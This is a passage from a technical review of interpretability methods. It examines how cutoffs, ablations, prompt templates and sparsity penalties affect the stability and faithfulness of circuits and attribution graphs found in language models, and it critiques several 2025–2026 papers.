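None of these comparisons keeps the scores fixed and changes only the cutoff. Every row changes at least one of the scoring formula, the aggregation and the ablation, and the search then sets the edge budget by stopping when the circuit connects. The results show that choices made before selection can change the circuit a great deal.

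The IOI circuits don't reproduce the behaviour of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, disagreeing with it on 69% to 82% of prompts. The five that use corrupted-prompt ablation have between 3 and 12 edges, yet all have the same error (69%) and the same KL divergence to two significant figures. One would expect this if the kept edges had almost no effect on the output. The subject–verb circuits disagree with the model on about 75% of prompts. Differences among circuits this poor are weak evidence about whether faithful circuits would differ.

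GPT-2 small is a better test, because its IOI circuits disagree with the model on only 10% to 14% of prompts. Three of the EAP-IG settings gave exactly the same 20 edges: median or sum with corrupted-prompt ablation, and sum with mean ablation. Taking the mean separately at each position changed only a few edges (an index of 0.78). The scoring formula was the main source of disagreement in this experiment. Plain EAP had an index of 0.39, and EAP-IG (activations) had an index of only 0.04, because its circuit has 5 edges and shares just one with the median circuit.

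### How often each edge comes back

Méloux and colleagues also varied the resampling, aggregation, ablation, scoring formula and pruning strategy at the same time in GPT-2 small. Of the 32,491 possible edges, 464 appeared in at least one of 330 circuits. Of these, 231 appeared in at least 10% of the circuits and 94 in at least 30%. The paper says that 7 edges appeared in over 80%, but its list of frequencies has only 4 above 80% and 7 above 70%.

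The small number of near-universal edges suggests instability, but the total of only 464 edges across all circuits also shows considerable agreement. The average circuit size equals the sum of the inclusion frequencies, and the published counts put it between about 56 and 116 edges. Even with 56 edges each, 330 randomly drawn circuits would together have covered about 14,000 edges. The methods select edges from a small part of the network but differ in which of those edges they keep.

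The most frequent edges aren't necessarily the most informative. The edge from the second-to-last MLP block to the output is the most frequent, at 91.5%, and many of the others connect one MLP block to another. Such edges might appear for almost any task. *Seeing Through Circuits* (2026), which repeats circuit discovery in image models, tests this by comparing the edges that appear in every run for different image classes. These edges differ between classes, so at least in those models they are not just general-purpose connections.

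Even highly stable circuits can perform poorly. In another experiment on GPT-2 small, Méloux and colleagues added random noise to the token embeddings instead of using the usual ablation. As the noise grew, the circuits generally became less stable and less faithful. Above an amplitude of 0.5, however, they became more stable but performed poorly.

### Separating the threshold from the other choices

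*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) comes closer to isolating the threshold's effect. It crosses seven choices on IOI in GPT-2 small: the discovery objective, ablation, corrupted prompts, metric, threshold, prompt variant and random seed. Every option comes from a published implementation, and Mahale fixed the analysis plan before the main run. One objective crashed, which left 15,840 combinations, and 7,561 of these produced a circuit that met the threshold rule.

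The median Jaccard index between pairs of circuits was 0.04. It is this low largely because the circuits vary in size from 10 edges to 10,000. About a third have 10 edges, and over a third have 5,000 or more. The index between a 10-edge circuit and one with 5,000 or more edges can't exceed 0.002, even if the larger one contains all 10 edges. Such pairs make up 23% of the total, so they account for nearly all of the lowest quarter of the results, where the index is about 0.002 or less.

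Mahale therefore also compares what an analyst would conclude from each circuit. A fixed rule turns every circuit into a short statement about which layers dominate and how widely the circuit is spread. Two random combinations led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The two most common statements attribute the behaviour to early layers (41% of combinations) and to late layers (28%). Holding one choice fixed at a time shows how much each contributes:

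| Choice held fixed | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| None | 73.2% |
| Random seed (which prompts are sampled) | 73.1% |
| Prompt variant | 72.3% |
| Corrupted prompts | 70.9% |
| Threshold | 70.7% |
| Discovery objective | 70.2% |
| Ablation | 70.1% |
| Metric | 59.4% |

Agreeing on a threshold would remove little of the disagreement. The threshold also explains only 4.1% of the variation in circuit size (on a logarithmic scale), while the combination of ablation and corrupted prompts explains 78.8%. These shares depend on the options in the grid, which has only three thresholds. A wider range would have given the threshold a larger share. The threshold rule is relative to the metric, so circuit size also depends partly on the metric. The rule rejected 78% of circuits under one metric and 0.3% under another, so over half of the surviving circuits come from one metric.

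When Mahale compared only circuits of the same size and left size out of the statements, 27% of pairs still differed in which layers dominate, compared with 38% for random circuits of matching sizes. Circuit discovery therefore carries information about the network, but on this task it often doesn't establish even whether early or late layers dominate.

### Overlap at a fixed edge budget

Wu and colleagues control for circuit size by plotting overlap against the edge budget. They draw four samples of 1,000 prompts from about 10,000 for each task, run discovery on each sample, and compute the Jaccard index for all six pairs of circuits. They repeat this at many budgets, each time comparing circuits of nearly equal size. They test GPT-2 small, GPT-2 XL and two Pythia models on the same three tasks as Méloux and colleagues, and run a separate search for each prompt template.

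At a given budget, CEAP's circuits overlapped about as much as EAP-IG's or more. Both methods used 200 steps between the corrupted and clean prompts, so coarse steps in EAP-IG probably don't explain the difference. Chance overlap doesn't explain it either, since the chance level is the same for both methods at the same budget. For GPT-2 small, that level is only 0.03 even with 2,000 edges.

Wu and colleagues attribute the improvement to their theorem that CEAP, unlike EAP-IG, always ranks separate branches by their true effects. The theorem holds because CEAP's score for a branch is the integral of a derivative along the path, which equals the total change in the branch's contribution to the output.

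However, the theorem doesn't by itself explain the better overlap, because it concerns the accuracy of a ranking. A method that puts two edges in the wrong order every time would still give perfectly stable circuits. Wu and colleagues argue that EAP-IG is a noisy approximation to CEAP, which is plausible, but they don't prove it. CEAP's circuits were also not consistently more faithful. On GPT-2 XL, they reached low error with fewer edges for nearly all subject–verb templates, but the results on IOI and Greater-Than were inconclusive.

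### Circuits that depend on the prompt template

A task such as subject–verb agreement can take many forms. "The teachers from the towns" and "The senators like to watch television shows and" both need a plural verb but have different structures. Wu and colleagues took 1,000 prompts from many templates and found a separate circuit for each prompt. In GPT-2 small, the subject–verb circuits formed two groups, with substantial overlap within each group and almost none between them.

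For example, the circuits found on two prompts, one about teachers and one about senators, have 712 and 754 edges and share about 164 of them. Their index is 0.126, roughly 11 times the chance level. On the teachers prompt, "The teachers the parent", the full model favours plural verbs by 0.12 in probability, but the senators circuit favours singular verbs by 0.22. The reverse swap works much better, with the teachers circuit favouring plural verbs by 0.26 on the senators prompt, compared with 0.35 for the full model. The paper presents this pair as an example of a failure, so the pair doesn't show how common such reversals are.

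The split is sharper on some tasks than on others. On Greater-Than, the circuits for most templates form a continuum. On IOI in GPT-2 small, the circuits have 6,000 edges, about 18% of the network, and still miss the faithfulness target that Wu and colleagues used on the other tasks. An earlier study of prompt-specific circuits used a different discovery algorithm and also found that circuits depend on the template.

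These results seem to conflict with the average index of 0.799 that Méloux and colleagues found for paraphrased prompts. The likely reason is that their circuits average over many prompts, while Wu and colleagues look at individual ones. Suppose a task has two templates, A and B, and three edges with these scores:

| Edge | Score on template A | Score on template B | Average with equal numbers of each |
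|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.05 |
| b | 0.00 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| c | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.07 |

With a cutoff of 0.06, separate searches find {a, c} for template A and {b, c} for template B. A search on the mixed prompts finds only {c}, and does so every time if the sample is large enough, but this circuit lacks each template's most important edge. With a cutoff of 0.04, the mixed search finds all three edges, which is more than either template needs. The right cutoff also depends on the mix of prompts. If 70% of them came from template A, the average for edge a would be 0.07, and the cutoff of 0.06 would give {a, c}.

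The paraphrasing experiment also left out subject–verb agreement, the task where Wu and colleagues show the clearest split. Both findings can therefore be right. Rewording the prompts may hardly change an averaged circuit, even though no single prompt uses that circuit.

Wu and colleagues conclude that finding one comprehensive circuit for a task may be impossible, because a task has an unlimited number of templates. They also found little sign that training sparser models solves the problem. If a task has only two clear groups of templates, a researcher could still describe both circuits, though new templates might require a third. Low overlap alone doesn't prove that the model uses different mechanisms, since Bayat Makou and colleagues found that circuits with an overlap index as low as 0.37 produced equivalent outputs.

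### Why some studies report high stability

Seth and colleagues report much steadier results with their library, CircuitKIT. They ran EAP-IG on three samples of prompts for each of six models on IOI and Greater-Than. The average Jaccard index was between 0.80 and 0.92 for all twelve combinations of model and task, which they describe as strong stability.

Their circuits consist of nodes (whole attention heads and MLP blocks) instead of edges. A node can stay in the circuit while its connections change, so node overlap should usually be higher than edge overlap. *CircuitSteer* (2026), which looks for circuits among learned features in Gemma-2-2B, reports both measures for the same reruns. On a toxicity task, the index was 0.77 for edges and 0.86 for nodes, and on sycophancy it was 0.58 and 0.62. Measuring nodes instead of edges therefore raised the index by 0.04 to 0.10 in that paper, far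 less than the gap between CircuitKIT and the bootstrap results.

Circuit size probably matters more. By default, CircuitKIT removes 30% of the nodes, which leaves 371 of 528 in Llama-3.2-1B. Any two circuits of that size share at least 214 nodes, so their Jaccard index can't be lower than 0.40, and random circuits would have an index of about 0.54. The cutoff also falls among the weakest nodes, so the result doesn't show whether a search for the top 5% would be stable.

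One can allow for chance by measuring how far the index lies between the chance level J₀ and 1:

(J − J₀) / (1 − J₀).

For Llama-3.2-1B, the two studies can be compared on the same tasks:

| Experiment | IOI: Jaccard | IOI: adjusted for chance | Greater-Than: Jaccard | Greater-Than: adjusted for chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seth and colleagues, new samples | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| Méloux and colleagues, fresh datasets | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
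| Méloux and colleagues, bootstrap | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.42 | 0.42 |

The adjustment barely changes the figures from Méloux and colleagues, because their circuits are tiny compared with the network. The comparison is rough, since nodes and edges aren't equivalent and the formula assumes all are equally likely to be chosen. Even so, most of the disagreement between the studies disappears in the second row. The results from fresh datasets, the closest match to what Seth and colleagues did, show similar raw overlap and higher adjusted overlap. The main conflict is within a single study, between the bootstrap results and everything else.

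The adjustment needs the share of nodes kept, which isn't always clear. For GPT-2 small on IOI, the reported index is 0.80. If the circuit keeps 70% of the nodes, the adjusted value is 0.57. But a printed example for the same model and task shows a circuit of 46 nodes, about 30% of the 156 in the network, which would make the adjusted value 0.76.

In some experiments, a high index is almost entirely due to chance. *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026) reran circuit extraction on models trained by reinforcement learning and compared the top 10 components from each run, which gave an index of 0.78 to 0.80. In the sparse versions of the models, random selections of the same size had an index of 0.75 to 0.77, about what one would get by choosing 10 components from a list of 12. The order of the components agreed across runs more clearly than chance would predict,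 so the reruns contained information that the index did not measure.

*Circuit Condensation* (2026), which retrains models to concentrate a behaviour in a smaller circuit, reports the index, containment and chance levels for three random seeds. On IOI, the index was only 0.53, but containment was 0.93, so the circuits differed mostly in how many edges they had. The index was 205 times the chance level. On the docstring task, the index was higher, at 0.76, but only 45 times the chance level, because the circuits keep a larger share of their network. A large multiple of chance shows that the overlap isn't accidental, but we can't use it to compare the stability of circuits of different sizes.

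## Cutoffs in attribution graphs

The circuits discussed so far mostly consist of attention heads and MLP blocks, and most are averaged over many prompts. An attribution graph covers a single prompt and uses much smaller units, called features. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers prune the graph before they read it. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) use a cutoff of 80% for nodes and then 98% for edges. They call these values arbitrary and chose them by hand to preserve the important paths while making the graph small enough to interpret.

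### From features to a graph

A single neuron in an MLP block often responds to several unrelated things, which makes it hard to interpret. Researchers therefore train a transcoder, a separate network that predicts an MLP block's output from its input using a large set of features. Only a few features are active at once, and a training penalty controls how many. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept. In the cross-layer transcoders that Ameisen and colleagues use, a feature reads from one layer and can write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

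To build the graph, they replace the MLP blocks with transcoder features and add back whatever the transcoder got wrong on this prompt. They also hold the attention patterns fixed. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a simple product:

edge from s to t = (activation of s) × (fixed weight from s to t).

The nodes in an attribution graph are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the transcoder's errors and the likely next tokens. In an example from *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026), Qwen-3 14B continues "Someone who handles financial records is" with "an". Its graph has features for "accountant", which feed into features that promote "an".

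Because attribution graphs hold attention patterns fixed, they miss any effect a word has by changing where the model attends, and keeping more edges does not recover it. Ameisen and colleagues traced how a model completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG". The word "National" had almost no influence in the graph, and they suspect that it works mainly by changing the attention patterns.

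### How the two cutoffs work

The pruning algorithm ranks nodes by their total influence on the output, including influence through other nodes:

1. Take the absolute value of every edge and divide it by the sum of all edges into the same target. The shares going into each node now add up to 1. Call the matrix of these shares A.
2. Add up the paths of every length: B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I.
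3. Read each node's influence on the possible next tokens from B, weighting each token by its probability.
4. Sort the nodes by influence and keep the top ones, up to 80% of the total.
5. Repeat the calculation on the remaining nodes. Score each edge by its share of the target's input times the target's influence, and keep the top edges, up to 98% of the total.

This works like a random walk that starts at the output and repeatedly steps back to one of the current node's inputs, chosen with probability equal to its share. A node's influence is the chance that the walk passes through it. Total influence is therefore the average number of nodes the walk visits, so a path through five nodes counts five times. Keeping 80% of this total doesn't mean explaining 80% of the output, an interpretation Ameisen and colleagues call very rough.

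Suppose the output depends only on feature a. Feature a gets 56% of its input from feature x, 40% from feature y and 4% directly from a token t. Features x and y get all their input from t.

| Node | Influence | Running share of total |
|---|---|---|
| t | 1.00 | 34% |
| a | 1.00 | 68% |
| x | 0.56 | 86% |
| y | 0.40 | 100% |

The smallest set that reaches 80% is t, a and x. The published pseudocode keeps a node only if the running share is still at or below the cutoff, so it would drop x as well. In a graph with thousands of nodes, this changes the result by only one node. The examples below use the smallest set that reaches the cutoff.

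Dropping y changes the edge scores. Feature x now supplies 93% of a's remaining input, and t supplies 7%. The edges from t to x, from x to a and from a to the output make up 97.7% of the new total, so a 98% edge cutoff also keeps the direct edge from t to a. Loosening the node cutoff to 95% would keep y but remove this direct edge, because the edge would then account for only 1.4% of the total and fall outside the same 98% edge cutoff.

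| Node cutoff | Edge cutoff | Edges kept |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 95% | t→a, a→output |
| 80% | 98% | t→x, x→a, t→a, a→output |
| 95% | 95% | t→x, x→a, t→y, y→a, a→output |

In the first graph, the token's only path to *a* is a direct edge that actually carries 4% of *a*'s input. In the last graph, the token acts on *a* only through *x* and *y*. If the node cutoff is fixed, graphs for different edge cutoffs are nested, like circuits cut from any fixed list of scores. Changing the node cutoff rescales the edges, so the graphs may no longer be nested.

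### Whether influence is the right ranking

Ameisen and colleagues tested the ranking of features by influence on 20 prompts, ablating every feature and measuring how much the model's predictions changed. A feature's total influence predicted the effect better than its direct edge to the output, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. For pairs of features, one feature's influence on the other in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with its measured effect. These results reasonably support the ranking, but they don't show that a cutoff of 80% is better than one of 70% or 90%.

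A feature can also strongly influence the output without helping the model choose between two answers. In the a/an task, Hanna and Ameisen found that only a small share of the total influence passes through features for the planned word, such as "accountant". They expect much of the rest to pass through features that make either article more likely. Yet setting the planning features to zero made the model less likely to produce a correct "an", and multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely in cases where the model had got it wrong. A tight influence cutoff could therefore remove the features that explain the choice and keep those that raise the probability of both articles.

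### The same percentage, different graphs

The number of nodes that an 80% cutoff keeps depends on how concentrated the influence is. If each node has r times the influence of the one before it, the top n nodes account for 1 − rⁿ of the total. Reaching 80% takes 3 nodes when r is 0.5, 16 when r is 0.9 and 161 when r is 0.99. Two graphs pruned at the same percentage can differ in size by a factor of 50.

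*DifFRACT* (Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov, 2026) shows a milder version of this in an image generator, FLUX.1[schnell]. The model turns noise into a picture in a few steps and processes image and text in two streams that exchange information through attention. Each graph explains one feature at one step. With the usual cutoffs of 80% and 98%, the median graph has 310 nodes for features in the image stream and 493 for features in the text stream. The text graphs may be larger just because their influence is spread more evenly, not because text features have more complicated causes.

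The cutoffs also prune much less here than in language models. Ameisen and colleagues typically end up with about 10 times fewer nodes and 500 times fewer edges. For Mazur and colleagues, the reductions are about 2.4 times and 10 times. Several choices other than the percentages probably contribute:

- The search computes the inputs of at most 1,000 features per graph, so it has already discarded much of the network before pruning starts.
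- It merges all the positions at which a feature is active into one node. For image targets this shrinks the graph about tenfold before pruning.
- It never prunes the nodes that represent transcoder errors.
- It applies the 80% cutoff to each stream separately.

The last choice affects which mechanisms can appear at all. If text features held 10% of the influence on an image feature, a joint 80% cutoff might remove all of them. Separate cutoffs keep the text features that account for most of that 10%, which makes sense in a study of how text affects images. But the presence of text nodes in the pruned graph is then partly a result of the pruning rule.

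People apply another cutoff when they read a pruned graph, because they inspect only some of the remaining nodes. Mazur's group built about 150 graphs and inspected 50 to 100 nodes in each, well below the median sizes after pruning. They tested the resulting hypotheses by changing features during image generation, and in ten experiments the people judging the images did not know which ones had been altered. These tests are better evidence for a hypothesis than its appearance in a pruned graph, whatever the cutoff.

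### Fixing the number of features

A feature budget avoids the problem of varying sizes because every method keeps the same number of features on every prompt. *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)* (Chen, He and Mesgarani, 2026) compared five ways of ranking cross-layer transcoder features at budgets of 50, 100, 200, 400 and 800. A feature active at two positions counts twice. The table gives the average KL divergence from the full model on IOI in Llama-3.2-1B; lower is better.

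| Ranking method | 50 features | 100 features | 200 features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient estimate (FAP) | 1.33 | 1.13 | 0.85 |
| Gradient estimate with interactions (FAP-Synergy) | 1.22 | 1.12 | 0.85 |
| Relevance patching (CLT-RelP) | 1.32 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
| Patching one feature at a time (FActP) | 1.26 | 1.24 | 1.22 |
| Size of activation | 1.59 | 1.52 | 1.32 |

The first three methods differ by 0.11 at 50 features and by only 0.02 at 200. Chen and colleagues report that they effectively converge from 400 features on, because a large enough budget includes most of the features that matter, regardless of their exact order. Someone comparing the methods only at 400 features would therefore conclude that the choice hardly matters, while someone comparing them at 50 would favour FAP-Synergy.

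The other two methods are still far behind at 200. FActP stalls because ablating a single feature often has no effect when other features compensate, the same problem that redundant edges caused for one-at-a-time scores. On average, only about 255 features in Llama-3.2-1B had any measurable effect when ablated alone, and FActP can't rank the rest. The convergence at 400 therefore applies only to three fairly similar methods.

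FAP-Synergy addresses redundancy and cooperation near the cutoff. For a feature b near the boundary and a feature c already safely inside, it computes

synergy(b, c) = M({b, c}) − M({b}) − M({c}),

where M measures how much of the behaviour the features restore. If the two restore more together than the sum of their separate effects, b moves up the ranking. One feature that responds to words starting with "J" fell just below the cutoff by its own score, but it strengthened a later feature for given names. FAP-Synergy kept it. At 50 features, the method about matched the fidelity that FAP and CLT-RelP needed 75 features to reach.

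At 200 features on this task, FAP and FAP-Synergy both recover only 43% of the model's logit difference, so methods can agree without their circuits being faithful. Showing that the two methods chose the same features would require measuring the overlap, since similar KL scores are not enough.

The larger budgets also made the graphs harder to interpret. On the docstring task in Llama-3.2-1B, Chen's group had a language model describe each selected feature, then tested whether text written from the description would activate it. The average score for FAP-Synergy fell from 0.77 at 50 features to 0.64 at 100, because features further down the ranking were harder to describe.

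### Repeating a conclusion at several cutoffs

A researcher can also check whether a conclusion depends on pruning. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) argue in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* that many transcoder features are copies of individual neurons. They identify these "neuron features" by how closely their input and output weights match those of one neuron. They pruned attribution graphs to different strengths to see whether neuron features are common in the graphs or appear only in their weakest parts.

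Neuron features made up 56% to 61% of the nodes in the last third of Gemma 3 4B's layers as the graph size went from 10 to 100 features per token, so they remained the majority there throughout this range. In early layers, they made up at most a third of the nodes across the transcoders tested. Their share fell further with tighter pruning, so any report of how common they are in early layers should state the cutoff.

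This check is useful because it tests the claim the researchers want to make. Individual nodes in a graph can change a lot between 10 and 100 features per token while the share of neuron features stays the same, so the result supports claims about the makeup of late layers but not about any particular feature or edge.

### CIRCUS: a vote across cutoffs

Parekh (2026), in *CIRCUS*, proposes pruning one attribution graph at many pairs of cutoffs and computing each edge's inclusion frequency across them. The idea resembles stability selection, a statistical method that repeats a selection many times, but here the data stay fixed and only the cutoffs change. Parekh sorts the edges into three tiers:

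- Core edges survive at every pair of cutoffs. Together they form the strict consensus circuit.
- Contingent edges survive at only some pairs but have high influence, so they may be alternative routes to the answer.
- Noise edges survive at few pairs and have little influence, so a researcher can reject them.

The experiments use Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B on short prompts such as "The capital of France is". In the main example, Parekh applied three pairs of cutoffs. "Influence retained" is the total influence in the pruned graph divided by the total in the full graph.

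| Graph | Edges | Influence retained |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes 60%, edges 95% | 625 | 0.78 |
| Nodes 80%, edges 98% | 6,917 | 0.88 |
| Nodes 90%, edges 99% | 25,478 | 0.93 |
| Union of all three | 25,478 | 0.93 |
| Strict consensus | 625 | 0.78 |
| Union cut to 625 edges by influence | 625 | 0.73 |

Parekh concludes that the consensus is about 40 times smaller than the union, keeps a similar amount of influence, and performs better than a circuit of the same size chosen by influence alone. Over 20 prompts, the consensus had between 625 and 1,288 edges and kept 83% of the influence on average.

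### What the consensus returns

In the table, the strict consensus has exactly as many edges as the smallest graph. Every consensus edge must also be in that graph, so the two are identical. Likewise, the union is identical to the largest graph. In this example, voting across settings gave the same graph as using a single setting.

The paper's table labels the 60% and 95% cutoffs "loose", but the caption correctly describes them as stricter. The cutoffs set how much influence to keep, so lower percentages mean tighter pruning. The consensus graph is the tightest of the three.

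The other results for this example follow from the nesting. The graphs' sizes alone give Jaccard indices of 0.02, 0.09 and 0.27 for the three pairs, with a mean of 0.13. Parekh reports the same mean for edges and a mean of 0.34 for nodes, and says a consensus exists despite this low overlap. But containment is 1.00 for every pair of edge sets, so the graphs differ only in size.

Parekh also left out each pair of cutoffs in turn. Without the tightest pair, the consensus grew from 625 edges to 6,917, the size of the middle graph. Leaving out either of the others changed nothing. The "threshold-robust" circuit therefore depends on the tightest thresholds in the set, although Parekh takes the result as evidence that no single strict setting drives the consensus. A different set of three pairs, whose tightest node cutoff was 65% and tightest edge cutoff 94%, gave 887 edges, 42% more than the original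 set.

Two of the paper's checks are weaker for the same reason. One requires the consensus to retain at least as much influence as the worst single graph, which it always does when the two are the same graph. The other compares the consensus with the union cut to 625 edges. The consensus in this comparison is an ordinary graph pruned by nodes first and then by edges, so its higher score (0.78 against 0.73) is evidence for that order of pruning, not evidence for or against voting.

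The tiers are also hard to apply in this example. Parekh counts 625 core edges with 47% of the influence, 6,214 contingent edges with 45%, and no noise. That leaves 18,639 edges, 73% of the union, without a tier. Still, the tightest setting would hide the contingent edges, so a researcher who reports only the core leaves out nearly half of the influence.

### A grid that isn't nested

Parekh also applied a grid of 25 cutoff pairs to the same attribution graph, combining node cutoffs of 60%, 70%, 80%, 90% and 95% with edge cutoffs from 95% to 99%. Although the grid includes the tightest pair from before, its consensus has only 180 edges, compared with 625 previously.

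This is possible because loosening the node cutoff can remove edges. In the earlier example with token t, the direct edge from t to a remained at node cutoffs of 60% and 80% but disappeared at 95%. The 25-pair grid includes many combinations of a loose node cutoff with a tight edge cutoff. Each of the 445 missing edges, which make up 71% of the tightest graph, must be absent from the graph produced by at least one of these combinations.

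If the grid includes the tightest pair of cutoffs, strict consensus can therefore never be larger than the graph from that pair. It equals that graph if every other setting keeps all of the graph's edges, and is smaller otherwise. If only the edge cutoff varies, the graphs are always nested and every vote threshold returns one of them, so voting adds information only when the node cutoff varies too.

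A smaller consensus isn't necessarily a better circuit. The three graphs for token t share only the edge from a to the output, so their consensus doesn't connect t to the output. Anyone using strict consensus should check that the surviving edges still form complete paths.

The 180-edge circuit retains 0.72 of the influence, whereas Parekh's ranking by influence alone retains only 0.63 with 200 edges. This is the best evidence in the paper that voting across a grid helps. However, the paper doesn't compare this circuit with one produced by a single, tighter pair of cutoffs that also leaves about 180 edges, so the gain may come from pruning nodes first, as in the three-pair example, rather than from voting.

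Influence retained may also overstate how much of the full graph a small graph preserves. Parekh computes it from the row-normalised matrix of the retained edges. If that means rescaling each node's remaining inputs to add up to 1, the graph with only t→a and a→output has a total influence of 2.00, against 2.96 for the full graph, so it scores 0.68 even though 96% of a's input came through nodes that were removed.

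The vote threshold is a new cutoff with a large effect of its own. In the 25-pair grid, it gave these circuits:

| Vote threshold | Edges | Influence retained |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8,178 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 1,588 | 0.82 |
| 1.0 | 180 | 0.72 |

The compression figure also depends on the grid. The union of the 25 graphs has at least 25,478 edges because the grid includes the pair of 90% and 99%. This makes the consensus at least 141 times smaller than the union. With three pairs, it is about 40 times smaller for the same model and prompt. The abstract of the ICML 2026 version of *CIRCUS* reports a consensus that is 28 times smaller than the union and retains 86% of the influence. These three ratios come from different choices of cutoffs or prompts, so they don't measure how compact the model's mechanism is.

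### The patching results

Parekh also tested the consensus from the full text on the model itself, using 20 prompts. Parekh zeroed half of the model's activations, chosen at random by layer and token position, and then restored the clean values at the places where the consensus circuit has nodes. The score is how much the logit of the right answer recovers. Two controls restored the same number of other places, one set chosen at random and the other matched to the consensus by layer and type of position. A second version of the test used activations from another prompt instead of zeros.

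| Corruption | Consensus | Random places | Matched places | Consensus beats random | Consensus beats matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zeros | 19.4 | 6.8 | 1.6 | 18 of 20 prompts | 17 of 20 prompts |
| Another prompt | 7.3 | 3.5 | 0.4 | 12 of 20 prompts | 13 of 20 prompts |

When activations are replaced with zeros, the advantage is large and unlikely to be due to chance. The paper's abstract gives p = 0.0004 for the comparison with matched places, but that value is for the random control (18 wins out of 20). The matched comparison has p = 0.0026, which is still strong evidence. When activations are replaced with those from another prompt, the average advantage remains, but the win counts are compatible with chance (p = 0.50 and 0.26).

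The reverse test gave a smaller difference. Zeroing the consensus places lowered the right answer's logit by 22.2 on average, compared with 20.1 for random places and 16.1 for matched ones. Zeroing random places was almost as harmful, so this test provides little evidence about whether the consensus places are special.

Both tests act on the whole residual stream at a layer and position, which carries far more than the selected features. They support the claim that the consensus points to important places in the network, but they don't test the consensus's individual edges, for much the same reason that source-level evaluation doesn't. They also don't compare the consensus with a graph from one ordinary pair of cutoffs, so they can't show whether voting found better places than a single tight setting would have.

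## Sparsity penalties set during training

Researchers build an attribution graph from features that have already been trained, and the sparsity setting used in that training limits what the graph's nodes can represent. Changing the pruning threshold later can add or remove nodes, but it can't split a feature that represents two concepts. Other researchers apply sparsity earlier, training the language model itself with most of its weights at zero, which changes the network the circuit comes from.

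### How the penalty shapes the features

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) uses a large set of features, called its dictionary, to describe the activations at one place in a model. The encoder gives each feature a strength, which is zero for most features. The decoder multiplies each feature's direction by its strength and adds up the results to rebuild the activation. Transcoders have the same design but predict an MLP block's output instead of rebuilding the activation they read.

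In the classic version, training minimises

‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ aᵢ,

where x is the activation, x̂ is the rebuilt version and aᵢ is the strength of feature i, which can't be negative. The second term is the L1 penalty. The average number of active features, known as L0, then depends on λ. A TopK SAE has no such penalty. It keeps the k features with the highest scores and sets the rest to zero, so the user chooses L0 directly.

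The L1 penalty used to train a sparse autoencoder (SAE) shrinks feature activations and removes weak concepts. Suppose a concept has strength s and one feature matches it exactly. The best activation a for that feature minimises (s − a)² + λa, where λ is the weight of the penalty. This gives a = s − λ/2, or zero if s is below λ/2. With λ = 0.4, a concept of strength 1.0 produces an activation of 0.8, and one of strength 0.15 produces no activation.

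The penalty also favours combined features. If two perpendicular directions are both present at strength 1, two separate features incur a total penalty of 2λ. A single feature that points along their sum has a strength of √2, so its penalty is about 1.41λ.

*Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) describes a related problem called absorption. A dictionary may have a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". Both apply to "lion", but the general feature may stay inactive there, leaving one fewer active feature. An attribution graph for a prompt about lions would then have no "starts with L" node, although a graph for a prompt about lemons might have one. In a larger dictionary, several specific features can also replace a general one, which is called splitting.

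### Two concepts and one active feature

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2025), in *Sparse but Wrong*, prove that too low an L0 makes an SAE mix concepts. In one of their examples, two concepts, A and B, have perpendicular directions. 40% of inputs contain only A, 40% contain both, and 20% contain neither. Every concept that is present has strength 1. The SAE has two features, and an active feature's strength is the length of the input's projection onto it.

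The table shows the average squared error of three possible dictionaries. The paper gives the first two figures for one active feature, and the others follow from the same set-up.

| Dictionary | At most one active feature | At most two active features |
|---|---|---|
| A, and B | 0.40 | 0.00 |
| A mixed with some B (60:40), and B | 0.15 | 0.37 |
| A, and "A and B together" | 0.00 | 0.60 |

When only one feature can be active at a time, the correct dictionary has to leave out either A or B whenever both concepts are present. Mixing some of B into A's feature lowers the resulting error, and a feature for "A and B together" removes it, so training moves away from the correct dictionary. When two features can be active, the correct dictionary is the only one of the three dictionaries without any error.

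If a later component reads only B, a circuit built on the correct dictionary can show an edge from B to that component. With the third dictionary, the edge would have to come from "A and B together", and a reader might conclude that the component also needs A.

### Evidence that L0 is often too low

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs on artificial data with 50 known concepts, of which 11 were present on average. With an L0 of 11, the SAE learned the right concepts. With an L0 of 5, mixing affected every feature. With an L0 of 18, some features were wrong but many were correct.

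Reconstruction error doesn't reveal this problem. At an L0 of 5, the trained SAE had an error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true concepts. Researchers often compare SAEs by their error at a given L0, and here they would reject the correct dictionary on that basis.

Nobody knows how many concepts are active in a real language model, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso measure how much the directions of different features overlap, using the average absolute cosine similarity between pairs. In the artificial data, this overlap was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. The features were also most useful for classifying text at an L0 of around 200. Most of the public SAEs they surveyed have an L0 below 100.

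The case against a very low L0 is strong, because the proof, the artificial data and both measures in language models agree. The case for an L0 of 200 is weaker, because the overlap in one Gemma layer stays close to its minimum over a wide range of L0, and the best value also depends on the size of the dictionary. When the SAE had only 25 features for the 50 artificial concepts, the best L0 was about 7.6 instead of 11.

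These experiments used SAEs, but the same pressure probably affects transcoders, since they also have to approximate a signal with few active features. Shabalin and Piotrowski give 10 to 100 as the practical L0 range for attribution graphs. If transcoders need about as many active features as these SAEs, many published graphs may contain nodes that are mixed features.

### Features that change with the random seed

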